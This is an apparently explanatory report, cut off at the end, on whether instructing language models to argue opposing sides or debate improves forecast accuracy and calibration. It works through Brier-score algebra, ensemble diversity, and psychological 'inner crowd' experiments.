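# Whether deliberately adopting opposing perspectives improves an AI system's judgment and calibration

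## What counts as an opposing perspective and as good judgment

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate quantities, give the probability of an event, and state how confident they are in an answer to an exam question. Researchers have tried to improve these judgments by making a model argue against itself. A prompt may tell it to suppose that its first answer was wrong, defend the side it did not choose, speak as a critic, or exchange arguments with other models. Several of these instructions come from experiments in which psychologists asked people to second-guess themselves. In this report, an opposing perspective is a viewpoint that someone tells a judge (a person or a model) to adopt because it conflicts with the judge's first answer or with another assigned viewpoint.

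### One question, five procedures

A user who asks a language model once for the probability that astronauts will land on the Moon before the end of 2028 gets one number, such as 0.35.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times, each in a fresh conversation, and averaging the results. It involves no opposition. Several estimates of one quantity from a single person or a single model make up an inner crowd. The usual way to pool discrete answers, such as those on a multiple-choice test, is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023. This method samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer.

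Or the user could show the model its own 0.35, ask it to assume that this figure is wrong and think of reasons why, and then request a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates is called dialectical bootstrapping, a technique that psychologists first tried on people. "Please estimate again" also produces a second estimate, so only a comparison of the two instructions can show whether assuming an error has any effect.

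A fourth procedure asks for one forecast from an optimist about space programmes and another from a pessimist. Each role combines a stance, which is a side of the question, with a persona, which is a character, profession or outlook. The prompt "Argue that the landing will slip past 2028" assigns only a stance. Following it is devil's advocacy, which means arguing an assigned side whatever one believes. "You are a meticulous analyst" assigns only a persona. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) wrote 100 personas for the experiments in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, including that analyst and a "Zen master communicating in koans". These two characters are different, but neither favours one answer to an arithmetic problem over another, so they are not opposing perspectives. When a prompt does assign a side, an experimenter has to check whether the model keeps to its role (its role fidelity), because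 if the pessimist drifts back to 0.35 by the second paragraph, its forecast no longer tests the pessimistic side.

Experimenters usually put a persona in the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation as a standing instruction. Adding a persona this way changes only that text, not the trained network.

The last procedure is multi-agent debate. In the protocol of Du and colleagues (2023), which Ferreira and colleagues adopt, several model instances ("agents") first answer independently. In each later round, every agent reads the others' previous answers and may keep or revise its own. After the last round, a majority vote decides the final answer. When the agents are all copies of one model with the same prompt, the debate contains no opposing perspective in the sense defined above, because nobody assigns sides and the copies disagree only by chance. A debate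 in which one agent must argue for the landing date and another against it is a different procedure, and results for one do not necessarily carry over to the other.

### Why one prompt yields many answers

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. Each draw affects the later ones, so if the model's reasoning about the Moon happens to start with budget overruns, the rest of the text, including the final number, will tend to reflect them.

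Temperature controls how random the draws are by rescaling the odds between tokens before each draw. If one token is three times as probable as another at temperature 1, the odds become nine to one at temperature 0.5 and about 1.7 to one at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Higher temperatures produce more diverse lines of reasoning but less consistent final answers, a trade-off that *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) formalizes.

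Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to this effect. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions. Some leading models also no longer let users choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature they set.

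Repeated samples from one model can differ very little. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model forecast each of 6,075 survey responses three times from the same input. About 96% of the total variance was between responses, and very little was between repeated calls. That share depends partly on how varied the responses were. Still, ten samples from one model are not ten independent opinions, which is the main reason to hope that an instruction to disagree might add something.

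In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) define a forecaster as a model version together with its prompt and the information it receives, so a new prompt makes a new forecaster even if the network is unchanged. This complicates experiments on opposition, because "Assume you were wrong" changes both the stance and the wording. To separate the two effects, a careful study also needs a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for opposition.

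### What a reasoning model does before it answers

Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before the reply, using reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that reach correct answers). These chains often already contain self-opposition. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected chains on 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1 and from DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base, and used another model to label them. Shifts of perspective were about 21 percentage points more common in R1's chains, after adjustment for length. On one chemistry problem, R1 interrupted itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while V3 reached a wrong answer without once disagreeing with itself. When the researchers rewarded small models only for accuracy and correct formatting,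 the models also began to question themselves and switch viewpoints without being asked to. Strengthening an internal feature linked to conversational surprise in a smaller relative of R1 raised its accuracy. This is better evidence of a causal role than the labels alone.

An "ordinary" answer from such a model therefore already contains some opposition, and an instruction to consider the other side may ask for something the model has just done. Forecasting may differ from chemistry here. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), cites work that read probabilities directly from models' internal activations and found that many forecasts were largely settled before the written reasoning began. If that holds widely, a model can write a good exchange of views without changing its forecast much.

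### Accuracy, calibration and resolution

For a question with one right answer, accuracy is simply the share of correct answers. For probabilities it means closeness to what happened, and there are two standard measures. Write p for the stated probability, o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and N for the number of forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)]

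Lower is better for both squared error and log loss, which differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a model forecasts 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen, its squared error is 0.98 and its log loss is 4.6. At a forecast of 0.999, the squared error is barely higher, but the log loss rises to 6.9, and at 1 it is infinite. A technique that pushes a model toward extreme probabilities can therefore look tolerable by squared error but terrible by log loss.

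Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events given 0.7, about 70% should occur. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the shortfall. It sorts forecasts into bands, takes the gap in each band b between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of forecasts n:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in b − frequency in b|

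Peng and colleagues use ten equal-width bands. In a multiple-choice test, stated confidence replaces the forecast, and the share of correct answers replaces the frequency.

Here are five invented forecasts, with the squared errors of a rival who says 0.6 every time because three of the five events happened.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Log loss | Squared error of a constant 0.6 |
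|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.916 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.511 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.349 | 0.24 |

Both events given 0.9 happened, one of the two given 0.4 happened, and the one given 0.1 did not. The gap between forecast and observed frequency is 0.1 in each group, so the ECE is 0.1. The rival gave every event 0.6, and 60% of them happened, so the rival's ECE is zero. That is a perfect score, but the forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. They lack resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference, at 0.24 for the rival's forecasts and 0.11 for the others.

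A short piece of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a forecaster says p on a group of questions and the event happens with frequency q. The expected squared error in that group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is miscalibration. Averaging over all the groups, and calling the overall base rate m, gives the decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

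Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average of (q − m)². Uncertainty is m(1 − m), which depends only on the questions. The forecasts in the table score 0.01 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.11, and the constant forecast scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use the same algebra in *Foresight Arena* to prove that a forecaster minimizes the expected Brier score only by stating the true probability. If the chance of a Moon landing by the deadline is 0.35, a pessimist who says 0.15 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected score. An assigned stance therefore makes an individual forecast worse if it moves the forecast away from a correct probability. Only averaging the slanted forecast with others can recover the loss, under conditions that the next section works out.

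*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, without letting them search for news. On questions that resolved after the study's training cutoff, the models' Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate. Claude Opus scored 0.193, with components of 0.012 for reliability, 0.034 for resolution and 0.215 for uncertainty, so perfect calibration would have lowered its score by only 0.012. Most of the possible improvement was in resolution, which usually requires information or insight about the particular question. Scores were better with web search, though on a different set of Polymarket questions, where *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.134 for a standard search agent running on GPT-5.4, better than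 the 0.149 of the market's own prices.

Longer deliberation does not reliably improve calibration either. Xu and colleagues note that reasoning variants had a higher ECE on prediction-market questions, apparently because extended deliberation raised confidence without adding evidence. Differences of this size also take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over market prices requires about 350 resolved forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 requires roughly four times as many. A study of opposition with 50 questions can easily miss a useful effect or report one that is noise.

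### The same number of answers

A debate among five agents generates at least five answers, and an optimist paired with a pessimist generates two. Comparing either with a single answer mixes the effect of opposition with the effect of having more answers, which can be large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%, but a simple vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The discussion therefore lowered accuracy by about three points on average. Across the published studies in the same audit, 53 of 123 apparent gains over a single greedy answer disappeared when the comparison was with several sampled answers.

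A fair test lets both methods generate the same number of answers. Dialectical bootstrapping, like pairing an optimist with a pessimist, has to beat the average of two ordinary estimates. Three agents debating for three rounds have to beat nine ordinary answers, the control that Ferreira and colleagues used. Both methods should also combine their answers in the same way, or a better averaging rule may be mistaken for a benefit of disagreement.

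Equal numbers of answers do not mean equal cost. Debaters must read one another, and in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues a debate consumed 3.4 times as many tokens as the nine samples it was up against. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as a debate among K agents over T rounds, when each agent reads only the previous round:

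KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, including the prompt. With three agents and three rounds, the debate uses as many tokens as 9 + 12r samples. If the answer is as long as the prompt, r is one half and the total is 15 samples.

Matching by number of answers therefore favours debate, so failing to beat nine samples is stronger evidence against debate than a narrow win is for it. A debate that narrowly beats nine samples might still lose to fifteen.

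## Why opposed estimates can reduce error, and when they cannot

If one estimate is too high and another is too low, their average is closer to the truth than at least one of them, and often closer than both. Opposition appeals to statisticians because a judge who argues against its own first answer may err in the opposite direction the second time. But two ordinary answers also sometimes err in opposite directions, so deliberate opposition is worth the effort only if five premises hold.

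1. The average of several estimates has a smaller squared error than its average member, by exactly the spread among the members.
2. An instruction to oppose changes the errors and not only the wording.
3. The instruction costs less in individual accuracy than it gains in spread.
4. Whoever combines the views keeps the information in them.
5. The result beats the same number of ordinary answers.

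The first premise is a theorem and holds for any set of numbers. The other four are empirical, and may hold for one model or kind of question but not another. We can still learn a good deal about them from algebra, including how bad a second estimate can be before it does harm. For a plain average, the fifth premise follows from the third if the experimenter measures accuracy and spread against an equally large set of ordinary answers. The fifth premise still needs its own test, because many experimenters compare with a single answer instead, and some combine the views by a vote or a judge's verdict, which the theorem does not cover.

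### An average against its members

Call the truth t, the two estimates x₁ and x₂, and their errors e₁ = x₁ − t and e₂ = x₂ − t. The error of the average is (e₁ + e₂)/2, and its square is

((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂²)/4

The average of the two squared errors is (e₁² + e₂²)/2. Subtracting the first quantity from the second leaves (e₁² − 2e₁e₂ + e₂²)/4, which is ((e₁ − e₂)/2)². The truth drops out of e₁ − e₂, because both errors contain the same t, so this difference equals x₁ − x₂. Hence

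((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − ((x₁ − x₂)/2)²

The last term is the spread, the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. If the true value is 100 and the estimates are 130 and 90, the squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. Each estimate is 20 away from their mean of 110, so the spread is 20², or 400. The squared error of the mean is 10², or 100, which equals 500 − 400.

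Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived the identity for any number of estimates with any positive weights that sum to one, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the spread "ambiguity", so the result is known as the ambiguity decomposition. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) show in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that it applies unchanged to probabilities and the Brier score, and they cite later work that extends it to other measures, including the log score.

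Anyone can compute the spread before the truth is known. The members' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread, because the squared error of the average cannot be negative. A large spread therefore means that at least one member has a large error. If an optimist says 0.9 and a pessimist says 0.1, the spread is 0.16, so their average Brier score must be 0.16 or worse.

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!", on the condition that the individual networks do not get worse. Their experiment shows why that condition matters. They trained five identical networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples, and made the networks differ by withholding different examples from each. With 40 examples withheld per network, the combined output was no more accurate than with none withheld. In other set-ups, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

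### How wrong a second estimate can be

The identity compares an average with its average member. Somebody who already has a first answer wants to know something else, which is whether averaging in a second one will improve on the first. Herzog and Hertwig, the psychologists who proposed dialectical bootstrapping, worked out the condition in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*. Let the first error be e, above zero. The average is better if |(e + e₂)/2| < e, which means that e + e₂ lies between −2e and 2e. Subtracting e from both ends gives the break-even rule:

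−3e < e₂ < e

If the truth is 100 and the first guess is 130, the error e is 30 and its square is 900. Averaging in a second guess reduces the error only if that guess lies between 10 and 130.

| Second guess | Its error | Average | Squared error of the average | Mean squared error of the two guesses | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | 110 | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| 30 | −70 | 80 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,500 |
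| 0 | −100 | 65 | 1,225 | 5,450 | 4,225 |

A second guess of 30 is much worse than the first guess, but averaging it in still reduces the error. Averaging in a second guess of 0 raises the squared error from 900 to 1,225. Even in that row, the squared error of the average is far lower than the mean squared error of the two guesses. An experimenter who shows only that a combined answer has a lower error than its parts have on average has therefore not shown that combining them improved on the first guess.

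All three second guesses bracket the truth, meaning they fall on the opposite side of it from the first. Without bracketing, averaging helps only if the second guess is more accurate than the first. Bracketing matters even more for absolute error. In Herzog and Hertwig's example, where the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is off by 15, no better on average than picking one at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average 95, which is off by only 5. Their participants' guesses bracketed the truth in only 13.6% of cases after they considered why they might be wrong, and in 7.9% after they simply guessed again.

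The helpful range is 4e wide, so it shrinks as the first answer improves. A second guess of 80 does harm after a first guess of 105, and any different second guess does harm if the first was correct. A standing instruction to disagree is therefore most dangerous on questions the judge already answers well. A well-calibrated judge could use the instruction only when it doubts its first answer, but such a judge would have less need of help with calibration.

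### Opposite pushes that cancel

Suppose a model estimates a quantity twice, once with an instruction to argue for a high figure and once with an instruction to argue for a low one. Both estimates contain an error c that the model makes on this question under any instruction, perhaps because it has the wrong population figure for a country. The first instruction adds a bias b and the second subtracts b′. Each estimate also contains random noise, n₁ or n₂, with variance s², and the correlation between the two is r. The errors are then

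e₁ = c + b + n₁

e₂ = c − b′ + n₂

The noise is zero on average, and (n₁ + n₂)/2 has variance (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4. The expected squared error of the average estimate is therefore

(c + (b − b′)/2)² + s²(1 + r)/2

Two ordinary estimates have no assigned biases, so the expected squared error of their average is c² + s²(1 + r)/2. If the debaters' assigned biases are equal and opposite, b − b′ is zero and the two expressions are the same. Averaging the debaters' estimates is then no more accurate than asking twice and averaging the answers, even though the debaters' estimates are far apart.

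This failure is easy to mistake for success. With c = 20, s² = 100, r = 0 and pushes of 15 each way, the high advocate has an expected squared error of 35² + 100 = 1,325 and the low advocate has 5² + 100 = 125, for a mean of 725. Averaging their estimates gives an expected squared error of 450, which is 38% lower than the advocates' mean error and 10% lower than the 500 expected from a single ordinary answer. But averaging two ordinary answers also gives 450, so the opposing pushes add no benefit.

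So any improvement must come from something other than the symmetry of the roles. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) sorts the effects of methods for combining forecasts into bias, information and noise, and these categories are useful here too. Opposition might lower r, so that more of the noise cancels. It might bring in evidence that the model would otherwise have overlooked, and so change c. Or the two pushes might be unequal in a way that happens to offset c.

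Noise offers little room for improvement. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) treats samples drawn from one model at a fixed temperature as approximately independent once the model's bias is set apart, which already puts r near zero. Most of the error is in c. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the length of a line formed by all the people in Australia holding hands. It used the logarithms of the answers, which differ by many powers of ten. Across ten models, the error common to all of a model's samples on a question accounted for about 87% of the mean squared error, and averaging five answers cut the typical error by only about 6%. On the Australian question, all five copies of one model sensibly multiplied population by arm span,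 but four of them reported a length about ten times smaller than the product in their working.

If the expected squared error of one answer is 1, these proportions give c² = 0.87 and s² = 0.13, and averaging two independent answers lowers the error to 0.935. If opposition made the noise in the two answers cancel perfectly (r = −1), the error would fall from 0.935 to 0.87, or by 7%. Reducing c by a tenth while leaving the noise unchanged would lower it from 0.935 to 0.77, or by 18%. An instruction that makes a model remember one relevant fact is therefore likely to reduce error more than one that only makes it vary its answers.

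More samples do not reduce c either. Rauhut and Lorenz (2011) proved in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind* that averaging T independent guesses from one person reduces the variance to s²/T but leaves the squared bias unchanged, so the average converges on the true value plus that person's bias.

The 87% comes from small open-weight models, most of which had to answer before giving their reasoning. The proportion may be lower for the best current systems. In the same experiments, the two models that reasoned first had less correlated results on exam questions and gained more from voting.

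### More spread without more accuracy

When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 on the Fermi problems, the spread of answers to the same question grew by 30 to 70%, but the accuracy of the combined answers did not change. By the ambiguity decomposition, the average error of the individual answers must have grown by about as much as the spread.

They also tested prompts meant to make errors less alike, using the combined estimates of five different models. Without these prompts, the combined estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth on 33.1% of questions. When each model followed a different complete template for making estimates, the figure was 36.3%, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Telling the models to reason in different systems of units, with the final calculation done in logarithms, lowered the figure to 25.0%. These prompts assign methods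 rather than sides, so they don't test opposition directly. But the results show that the third premise can fail badly, because a prompt can make the members so much worse that no added variety makes up for it.

Spread is also different from independence of errors. Two copies of a model can give widely scattered answers that are nearly all too high. It is also possible for two forecasters to give similar answers on every question and still err in opposite directions. An error correlation measured across many questions, such as the average of 0.77 among three companies' models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), mostly reflects errors that the forecasters share, which correspond to c in the model above. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also distinguishes spread from independence. Its trained rule for combining 15 models' forecasts tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike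 the others', and the weights depended almost not at all on each model's own accuracy.

### When unequal pushes help

One experimental design deliberately pushes people's estimates in opposite directions, and it works better than the cancellation argument implies. It uses anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas (2023), in *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds*, asked half of a crowd whether a quantity was above or below a very low figure and the other half whether it was above or below a very high one. Everyone then gave a best estimate, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

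Three experiments tested this in people. In the first, 120 Americans estimated 14 quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. In the second, 396 Argentinians estimated 30 percentages, always with anchors of 5% and 95%. In the third, 620 Americans forecast the next week's COVID-19 cases and deaths. In all three, the individual estimates got worse, but their spread grew by more than the individual error did, and their average was closer to the truth than that of an unanchored crowd of the same size. These results support premises three and five together. The statistical tests overstate the certainty because they treat resampled groups as new data. The first experiment's test, for example, has 998 degrees of freedom from 120 participants. The number of questions (14, 30 and 2) is a better guide to how far the result generalizes.

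The improvement came from unequal pushes. In the researchers' simulated example, the true height is 324 metres, an unanchored crowd averages 250, and the anchors are 10 and 1,000. With their settings, the low anchor pulls its half of the crowd down to about 109 and the high anchor pulls the other half up to about 488, so the combined average is about 299. In the notation above, c is −74, and the pushes of +238 and −141 shift the average by about +48, towards the true height.

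They derived a general condition for when the method works. Suppose both anchors have the same weight w, so that an anchored group's estimate is w times the anchor plus (1 − w) times the crowd's usual average. The method then works if the midpoint of the two anchors is on the same side of the usual average as the truth, and no further from that average than 2|c|/w, where |c| is the distance between the average and the truth. For the Eiffel Tower with w = 0.5, the midpoint can be anywhere between 250 and 546 metres, and the actual midpoint is 505.

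People who need the estimate don't know, though, whether the truth lies above or below the usual average. If unequal pushes produce a net shift of d, and c is as likely to be positive as negative, the expected squared bias is the average of (c + d)² and (−c + d)², which is c² + d². The shift therefore adds error unless something makes it more likely to go toward the truth.

The participants' own knowledge seems to have provided that tie. In the second experiment, an anchor pulled less strongly the further it was from the correct answer (a correlation of −0.56, with the pull measured in logarithms). When the correct percentage was below 50, the unanchored group guessed too high, while the low-anchor group's estimates did not differ significantly from the truth. People evidently knew enough to resist the less plausible anchor. *Effective utilization of anchor-biased estimates for the wisdom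 of crowds* also found that an anchor could make estimates more or less accurate, depending on the true value.

The same condition applies when a language model is assigned opposing sides. Opposition improves the average if arguing the wrong side moves the model's estimate less far from its neutral estimate than arguing the right side does. If the model argues both sides equally strongly, the two shifts cancel and the average stays at the neutral estimate.

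### What forced balance does to probabilities

Opposing errors are harder to cancel because probabilities are bounded at 0 and 1. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.9. A neutral forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and no other forecast does better. An advocate for the event can overstate its chance by at most 0.1 and says 0.95. An advocate against it can understate the chance by up to 0.9 and says 0.30. Their average is 0.625, which is 0.275 too low, and its expected score is 0.275² + 0.09, or about 0.166. This is better than the mean of the advocates' own scores, about 0.271, so the first premise holds, as it must. The user would still have been much better off with the neutral forecast.

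Now suppose that the true chance is 0.7 and the first forecast is an overconfident 0.95. Its expected score is 0.25² + 0.21, or about 0.273. Considering the other side yields a second forecast of 0.55, and the average of 0.75 scores about 0.213. Because the first forecast is 0.25 too high, the break-even rule allows the second to be as much as 0.75 too low. No probability is below zero, so averaging with any second forecast under 0.95 would have improved the expected score. An overconfident forecast is therefore likely to improve when averaged with an opposing one, but averaging a correct forecast with any different one makes the expected score worse.

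Over many questions, the harm takes two forms. The next table uses a hypothetical set of events, half with a true chance of 0.9 and half with a true chance of 0.1. It splits each expected Brier score into the components introduced earlier (reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where uncertainty is 0.25 throughout).

| Forecasts | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Expected Brier score |
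|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Lopsided advocates: average of 0.625 or 0.375 | 0.076 | 0.16 | 0.166 |
| Equally persuasive advocates: average of 0.5 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The lopsided advocates in the second row produce underconfident forecasts, but likely events still get higher numbers than unlikely ones. A user with a record of past results could learn that events forecast at 0.625 happen 90% of the time, and correct for it. In the third row, one advocate says 0.8 and the other 0.2 on every question, however strong the evidence. The combined forecasts are therefore all the same, so they have no resolution and no correction can restore it. Yet their expected calibration error is zero, as it was for the constant forecast of 0.6 earlier, while the correctable forecasts in the second row have an error of 0.275. A prompt that demands balanced treatment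 of both sides can thus improve measured calibration while making the forecasts useless.

### What a plain average throws away

Averaging can lose information even when both forecasters are well calibrated. For example, suppose an event has a prior chance of one half, and two forecasters each see a different clue. Each clue independently points the right way 80% of the time, so each forecaster correctly says 0.8 or 0.2. If both say 0.8, multiplying the 4 to 1 odds from each clue gives combined odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. The average is still 0.8. About 94% of the events to which the average assigns 80% will happen, so the average is underconfident.

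The average still beats either forecaster alone, with an expected Brier score of 0.131 against 0.16. Someone who saw both clues and combined them properly would score 0.118. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight.

Random error also pulls the average of forecasts near 0 or 1 toward 0.5. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.97, an error can raise the stated number by at most 0.03 but can lower it by much more. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* identifies this effect as one cause of underconfident averages and notes that the median avoids this bias.

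The usual remedy is to push the average back toward 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. A weighted average "does not behave as if it collects information from the forecasters" (Satopää and Ungar, 2015), and extremizing is a way to make up for that. Satopää (2014) cites an empirical study in which extremizing improved the averaged forecasts of international events.

Extremizing suits opposed answers from one model only if the answers rest on different evidence. If two copies of a model have seen the same clue and both say 0.8, the right combined forecast is 0.8. Pushing it to 0.94 would worsen the expected score from 0.16 to about 0.18. Agreement between an assigned critic and an assigned supporter justifies extra confidence only if the critic consulted evidence that the supporter did not. Giving the agents different documents is one way to arrange this. Xu and colleagues cite work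 in which agents with separate pieces of evidence were less prone to herding and made larger revisions to their forecasts than agents that all read the same material.

As the number of samples grows, a vote among a model's answers settles on its most common answer, right or wrong. If a model picks the right one of two options 40% of the time, a majority of three independent samples is right only about 35% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised one model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 on three sets of exam questions and collected 30 answers to each question. The share of questions with at least one right answer rose by 8 to 14 percentage points, but the accuracy of the vote barely changed, because the extra variety included wrong answers as well as right ones. An opposing answer can improve a vote only if it changes which answer is most common. If it doesn't, a right answer helps only if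 someone recognizes it.

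## Second guesses from one person

Psychologists were asking people the same question twice and averaging the answers years before anyone prompted a language model to critique its own answers. Some simply repeated the question. Others told people to assume their first answer was wrong, decide whether it was too high or too low, or imagine a critic. Comparing the two methods shows what taking an opposing view adds beyond asking again.

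### Guessing again, at once or after three weeks

The best-known experiment is in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, which Edward Vul and Hal Pashler published in 2008. They asked 428 people online eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports were in the United States (then 30.3%). Afterwards they unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each question, which 255 people gave immediately and 173 gave three weeks later.

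*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, using an analysis registered in advance. The table gives mean squared errors for both experiments, in squared percentage points.

| Experiment | Second guess | People | First guess | Second guess alone | Average of the two | Reduction from first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
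| Vul and Pashler | At once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8.5% |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 17.5% |
| Steegen and colleagues | At once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8.1% |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 9.7% |

Vul and Pashler's 95% intervals for the reduction were 2.5 to 10.4% without a delay and 11.6 to 20.4% with one. The table's figures for their two groups, 8.5% and 17.5%, come from the group means and lie within those intervals. In all four groups the second guess was worse than the first, so people had not simply looked up the answers between guesses.

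These figures imply that the second guess contained some information that the first lacked. Suppose instead that a person has one best estimate in memory and, when asked for another, adds a random amount to it. The second guess would then contain the whole error of the first, plus some noise. In Vul and Pashler's immediate group, the noise would account for 638 − 555 = 83 of the second guess's error. Averaging the two guesses would keep a quarter of that noise, giving an error of 555 + 21 = 576, but the actual figure was 508. In the delayed group, the same calculation gives 559, but the actual figure was 447.

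Vul and Pashler concluded that people hold a range of plausible values for a quantity and that each guess is a draw from this range. If the draws were independent, first and second guesses would be equally accurate on average, but the second guesses were worse. One likely reason is that the experimenters asked for a different number, so participants couldn't repeat the value that had seemed best.

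A delay should make the second guess more independent of the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that this is because people find it harder over time to recall their first estimate and the knowledge they based it on. The evidence from these two experiments is mixed. In Leuven, waiting three weeks increased the gain over the second guess but made no significant difference to the gain over the first. In Vul and Pashler's data, a delay increased the gain over the first guess but made no significant difference to the gain over the second.

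### How far guessing again can go

If two guesses are better than one, more guesses might be better still. Rauhut and Lorenz had 144 participants at ETH Zürich give five answers in a row to questions about Switzerland, with 48 people answering each of six questions. The participants knew in advance that they would answer five times, and they earned money for every guess that came close.

The researchers valued these extra guesses by calculating how many different people, each asked once, would give an equally accurate average. Two guesses from one person were worth 1.1 people. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of guesses raised this only to 1.28. On the same scale, the two guesses in Vul and Pashler's experiment were worth 1.11 people without a delay and 1.32 with one.

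The result varied by question. Unlimited guessing by one person was as good as asking 2.70 people about the country's population density and 2.18 about the length of its border with Italy, but only 0.88 about the number of rapes police recorded in a year. On that last question, people did worse if they kept guessing than if they stopped after their first answer. Independent draws from a fixed range cannot produce that pattern. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that participants convinced themselves that their first guess was right, or that their guesses became wilder as they went on.

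Six questions are weak evidence for a general limit. A much larger test came from the Dutch chain Holland Casino. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, its visitors could guess the number of objects in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed all 1,165,234 guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Because some guesses were extremely high, they measured errors on a logarithmic scale.

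About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Averaging a player's first two guesses lowered the squared error by 14 to 21% compared with the first guess, and by about 10% compared with the second. Unlike the laboratory participants, these players were more accurate the second time, so part of the gain over the first guess came from learning rather than averaging.

The researchers' model of the errors shows why more guesses soon stop helping. They write each error as μ + u + v. The first part, μ, is a bias that everyone shares. The second, u, belongs to one player and stays the same from guess to guess, and its variance across players is τ². The last, v, is fresh noise with variance σ². The expected squared errors are then

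average of T different people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

average of t guesses from one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/t

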